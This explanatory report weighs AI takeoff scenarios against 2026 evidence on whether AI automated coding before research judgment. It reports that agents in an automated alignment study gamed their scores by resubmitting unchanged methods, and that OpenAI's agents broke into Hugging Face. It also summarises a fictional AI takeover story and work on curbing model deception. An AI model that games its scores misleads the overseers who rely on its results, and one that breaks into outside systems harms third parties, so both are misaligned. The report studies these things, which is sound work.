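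Readers of *A History of the Future, 2025-2040* disputed the slow takeoff. One agreed that experiments would be a bottleneck but still calculated that superintelligence would follow within a year. In reply to a similar objection, L Rudolf L said that AI research in the scenario does become extraordinarily fast after 2028, but people hardly notice because AIs still need expensive experiments and almost nothing else is held back by a lack of raw intelligence.

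That reply is hard to reconcile with another part of the story. In the early 2030s, AI is still only about as good as people at long tasks with no clear measure of success, which describes much of research taste. Suppose this lasts three years after 2028, and AI research runs five times as fast as it would with people alone, the uplift Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed for a superhuman coder. Those three years would produce as much research as people alone would in 15. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% interval for the whole gap between coder and researcher was 1.5 to 10 years. So either research taste is much harder to learn than they thought, or research in the story isn't as fast as L Rudolf L's reply suggests.

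Another reader asked why AI companies wouldn't have found some way to teach these skills by 2031, given that people learn them in a lifetime. L Rudolf L's best answer is that long tasks are an inefficient way to train AI, because the model has to take many steps in sequence before it gets feedback on whether it succeeded. This is a reason to expect a delay after coding is automated, but it gives little idea of how long the delay would be.

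### Clymer's uninterrupted chain

Joshua Clymer, a technical AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, describes much faster progress in the story *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (2025). It begins in early 2025 with models that can operate a computer. Their abilities grow faster and faster, and training in which AI repeatedly improves itself produces a far more powerful successor, U3. U3 rapidly automates research and development inside its parent company and then becomes superintelligent.

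In the story, U3 is not stopped by a lack of research taste or a shortage of chips. *Blueprint for AI Armageddon*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast episode that includes a reading of the story, describes it as "fictional yet plausible" and grounded in current trends. The story illustrates how the research-first chain could run in two years, but it comes with no independent estimate of how likely that is.

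### Which steps are optional

The Centre for Future Generations' scenarios and L Rudolf L's share only the early lead of coding. This is weaker evidence that coding will come first than it may appear. The Centre took advice from Kokotajlo, Lifland and Davidson and used AI 2027's estimates of computing power as an upper bound for its own, so its scenarios aren't an independent check on theirs.

Automated coding may not lead to automated research if nobody finds a reliable way to train research taste, or if companies would rather sell the AI they have. Even a company with automated researchers may not reach superintelligence soon, because it could run short of compute for experiments or lose its government's permission to continue. The automation of office work has no fixed place in the sequence. It can come before automated research, or AI may change office work a great deal without ever automating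 research.

These paths would be hard to tell apart at the start. In AI 2027, Take-off and Big AI, AI speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.5 at some point in the first half of 2026. A speedup of that size is compatible with superintelligence arriving in 2027, in 2029 or not at all this decade. The ability to pick the experiments worth running would be a better early sign, because the agents in Take-off learn to do this in 2027 and those in Big AI do not.

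## Has coding been automated before research judgment?

By October 2026, AI was better at coding than at judging what to research. AI wrote most of the new code at Anthropic, and in an independent test of AI research it did all the engineering but made poor research decisions. Researchers whom Epoch AI interviewed in 2024 had expected this order, because they considered engineering easier to automate than coming up with ideas. But no company had shown that it could do without its coders, so AI hadn't reached even the automated coder (AC) milestone.

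Much of the evidence comes from companies that sell the AI they are measuring, including Anthropic and OpenAI, whose figures on their own work are all self-reported. *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, concluded that the existing evidence was insufficient to measure the automation of AI research and that outsiders depend almost entirely on patchy information that companies choose to release.

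### How much of the coding AI does

The most detailed company figures are in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026:

| Measurement | Earlier result | Later result | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code written by Claude | Low single digits before February 2025 | Over 80% in May 2026 | Coding |
| Code merged per engineer per day | 2024 level | 8 times as much in the second quarter of 2026 | Coding, by volume |
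| Success on the most open-ended coding sessions | About 26% six months earlier | 76% in May 2026 | Mostly coding |
| Speed-up of a small model's training code | About 3 times in May 2025 | About 52 times in April 2026 | Coding towards a fixed goal |
| Choosing a better next step than the researcher did | 51% in November 2025 | 64% in April 2026 | Research taste |

In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within twelve. That autumn, in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, Redwood Research doubted that AI had reached 90% even at Anthropic. Amodei's dates were too early, but by Anthropic's count Claude's share rose from almost nothing to most of the code in about fifteen months.

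AI can write most of a company's code without reaching the automated coder milestone, which requires AI to be able to replace the company's entire coding staff. It can even do so without reducing the amount of code people write. If an engineer merged 100 lines a day in 2024 and now merges 800, with Claude writing 80% of them, the engineer still writes 160, more than before. Claude's share would have to exceed 87.5% before the engineer wrote less than in 2024. These are averages, though, and one Anthropic employee had written no code for about five months.

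A count of lines also treats easy and hard work alike. Anthropic's engineers still set the goals and review the results, and in about a quarter of the most open-ended sessions Claude didn't clearly succeed without correction. A company that had dismissed its coders would have nobody to correct Claude. Anthropic also estimated that automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. That would have helped, since those bugs had reached users, but the review would have missed the rest.

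The rise from 26% to 76% still matters for the forecasts. FutureSearch's forecasters had worried most about whether AI could work from vague instructions, and these sessions involve problems with no clear specification. In one, Claude took about two hours to find the obscure setting that was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, a search that would normally have taken a person two or three days. If the ratings are reliable, the gap is closing quickly. But another copy of Claude made the ratings, and diagnosing a crash takes different skills from choosing a research project.

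More code doesn't necessarily mean more finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads (reported by MIT Sloan in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, September 2026). Someone still has to decide what to build and whether it's ready, and users have to want it. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI similarly expects the AI research tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks.

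### Open questions without a score

The most direct independent test of whether AI can do the parts of research other than coding came in the summer of 2026. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) describe what they call a shadow evaluation. They gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked the researchers who wrote those papers to grade the results. The agents couldn't look up the findings, and the graders had spent months on the same questions.

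Both papers were submissions to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One studied the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other looked for a way to detect when a model that works on spreadsheet-like tables starts receiving a different kind of data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to rented chips.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing servers, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People fixed one bug in the software that ran the agents, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing. The agents did better than most of the team had expected, as nine of eleven collaborators had predicted in a survey beforehand that they would get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

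The original authors nevertheless rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but that the agents made poor decisions once results came in. The persona agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other agent discarded six approaches within fourteen hours, on weak evidence, and then wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the requested kind could exist, with 110 hours still left.

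Within research taste, these agents were much better at proposing a first hypothesis than at deciding what a failed test meant. They also used feedback badly. An AI reviewer read the finished draft and found many of the flaws the human experts later raised, and in fifteen rounds it never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

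The AI reviewer's performance raises the possibility that AI can recognise poor research before it can produce good research. If so, a company could use AI reviewers to train models to do better research, much as OpenBrain does in AI 2027 once its models can judge subjective work. But both papers were bad, so the test can't distinguish a good reviewer from one that rejects everything.

Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew they were reading an AI's writing. They might also have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. To check that the result didn't depend on one model, they repeated the data-change question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software. It made better use of real-world data but otherwise failed in much the same way, and spent its whole $3,000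 in just over two days. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra might do better.

### The same model with a score to improve

Claude Opus 4.8 did much better when it had a score to work towards. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used it to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). Two of the three worked at Anthropic or in its fellows programme, so the test isn't independent, though the team published its code and benchmarks.

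Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and received its scores on three to five benchmarks. It then posted the result for the other agents to build on. The total score was the geometric mean, across benchmarks, of the fraction of the gap to perfect behaviour that the method closed. A method that closed half the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third therefore scored zero, which discouraged agents from improving only the easiest test.

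For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety had up to eight hours each and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The agents' gains also carried over to an unseen benchmark and to larger models in all ten problems.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the agents. The human researchers had one attempt and never saw a result, while the agents' best method was selected from roughly 150. The human baseline was also weak on three of the seven problems, where no human idea both improved the scores and preserved the model's general abilities.

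With that many attempts, an AI can succeed despite poor research taste. Suppose 2% of an AI's ideas work, compared with 20% of a researcher's. If the AI makes 150 independent attempts, it has about a 95% chance of at least one success, while a researcher who makes one attempt has a 20% chance. If experiments were so expensive that the AI could try only five ideas, its chance would fall to about 10%.

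A second experiment comes closer to measuring research taste. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30, and the two groups performed about equally well. But the agents could see their scores and abandon a human idea that wasn't working, so the starting point mattered less than it would in a project with slow feedback. The agents also mostly used familiar methods. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods were versions of the same basic technique.

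An earlier Anthropic project had a similar result. Two researchers spent about a week on a problem in which a weak AI has to supervise a stronger one, and closed 23% of the gap. Claude agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing. People chose the problem and the scoring, and Anthropic acknowledges that the result didn't transfer cleanly to its full-sized models.

Some real work at AI companies can be scored. In another test by Chen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The best of more than 50 attempts scored 65% on an automated behaviour audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. An AI can therefore improve parts of its successor before it can choose research questions well.

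That approach is harder to apply to problems that appear only after days of work, since each attempt takes so long. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) adds that important safety research includes vague tasks whose results are hard to check. Such work could look convincing but contain errors that neither people nor AI notice. Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating even on tasks with clear scores, in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. The rate is low, and none of the reported results came from cheating, but the agents did little to avoid detection.

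### Direct tests of research taste

Anthropic has tried to measure research judgment separately from coding. It found 129 moments in real sessions when a researcher took an unhelpful direction and later corrected it. It showed Claude only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether Claude's proposed step or the researcher's was better.

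Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of these comparisons and Claude Mythos Preview won 64%. With 129 moments, the margin of error on each figure is about eight percentage points, so there was probably some improvement, but its size is uncertain. Every moment was one where the researcher chose badly, so a score above 50% doesn't mean that Claude has better taste than Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic makes this point too, and uses the test mainly to compare its models with one another.

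The test also covers only the next step in an investigation that someone has already chosen. Deciding which investigation to start is a larger part of taste. Anthropic still considers that a human strength, along with knowing which results to trust and when an approach is a dead end. The agents in the shadow evaluation were weakest at judging which results to trust and recognizing dead ends.

A more objective test would be to ask an AI to predict an experiment's result before anyone runs it. Researchers could then check the prediction against the actual result instead of having Claude judge Claude. Chen and colleagues propose training AI to make such predictions, so that expensive experiments go to the most promising ideas. In preliminary results from P-Zero Research, Claude Opus 5 matched experts on research tasks with checkable answers. This suggests that AI may already be good at the measurable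 part of taste, but it is weaker evidence about open questions such as those in the shadow evaluation.

### What AI companies delegate

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that does clearly specified research under human direction, including work that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition leaves most research judgment to people, who still set OpenAI's priorities and decide which ideas to pursue.

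The intern also needs human help. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours required at least one human intervention. This figure excludes failed tasks, so it overstates how well agents do on all the tasks they attempt. OpenAI expects to have a full automated AI researcher by March 2028.

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. That ratio measures how much work people give to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace, as eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out. For example, three agents might spend a day on variants that no human would have bothered to try.

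OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work, using Epoch AI's list of research tasks. Code was the largest category in January, and technical help and experiment monitoring had grown considerably by August. High-level planning remained a very small share. This fits the view that research judgment is being automated later than coding, although counting words exaggerates the difference, because a decision to cancel a project may take one sentence while the project's code takes thousands of lines.

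Anthropic's measure covers a similar range of work. In August, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its* gives 1% in March as the starting point.) On the six-level scale that Anthropic used, the fourth and fifth levels are the most relevant:

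- **Collaborates:** AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At least this much was true of over 90% of the work.
- **Leads:** AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

Anthropic reports no work at the highest level, where AI would find the problem, develop and test a solution, and deploy it without people. Claude can therefore "lead" a project that a person chose, so the 26% mainly measures how much of the execution people delegate, not how good Claude's research judgment is.

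Anthropic compiled the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to make the ratings. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company also plans to embed outside evaluators with access comparable to its employees'. They could check whether people outside Anthropic would also classify the same work as AI-led.

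### Whether AI has sped up AI progress

If AI were taking over research judgment as well as coding, AI progress should speed up sharply. In a March 2026 poll of 130 members of Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent said they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's tests, reports no sustained doubling in the pace of AI progress due to AI.

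The two findings are compatible because a researcher's output is only one part of progress. In the earlier example of a ten-day experiment with four days of coding, quadrupling the coding speed makes research only about 1.4 times as fast. A speed-up of "less than double" is consistent with AI 2027's figure of 1.5 for early 2026, but also with 1.1, and nobody has measured the speed-up well enough to distinguish between them.

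METR's study of programmers was skewed by who was willing to take part, which shows how hard it is to measure even the speed-up of individual workers. Staff surveys have other problems. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't easily automate the jobs of Anthropic's entry-level researchers. The claim depended mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because the model had already reached the top of most of the company's tests of autonomous work.

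METR (2026) concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse and poorly framed. Earlier METR research had also shown that people find such questions hard to answer accurately. METR added that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could replace researchers entirely. A company that watches only for full replacement could miss a large acceleration.

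### Whether companies put internal research first

AI 2027 also assumes that the leading company will use its best AI mainly to build better AI. FutureSearch doubted this from the start because companies might prefer commercial success. It revisited the question in an October 2025 review, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *AI 2027, 6 Months Later*. Of the companies it assessed, only Anthropic had recently begun focusing heavily on using coding agents to speed up its own research. OpenAI had moved strongly towards consumer products such as its Sora video app. Google DeepMind had continued much as before, emphasizing fundamental research, and xAI was working on its chatbot and on recommendations for the social network X.

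Ten months later, by mid-August 2026, OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay, or about $150,000 over 250 working days. The top tenth used more than $7,000 a day. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time on its main internal platform. At least at these two companies, internal research had become a major use of AI.

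FutureSearch's condition was that at least one company would devote most of its resources to AI for its own use, and neither company's figures show that. OpenAI also did not always put speed first. After its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, it paused some training of its latest models for two weeks while it improved security. When it later restricted work on GPT-6 Astra, its researchers moved much of the computing power to other models. This made up for about 85% of the reduction, so the restrictions slowed work on Astra much more than they reduced the total computing power used for this kind of training.

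### Skills that didn't wait for automated research

Other skills reached expert level while people were still directing AI research:

- **Mathematics:** GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark, and Epoch AI declared that tier saturated, as QbitAI reported in September 2026 in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*
- **Cyber attack:** OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) named GPT-6 Astra the company's first model at its "Critical" level of cyber capability.
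- **Persuasion:** In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI out-argued debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

AI reached these levels without first becoming a superhuman researcher. In mathematics, hacking and coding, an AI can often find out quickly whether it has succeeded. Success is less clear-cut in persuasion, but a canvasser knows within minutes whether someone has donated. AI-written code probably helped build these models, but people at OpenAI and Anthropic still chose the research behind them.
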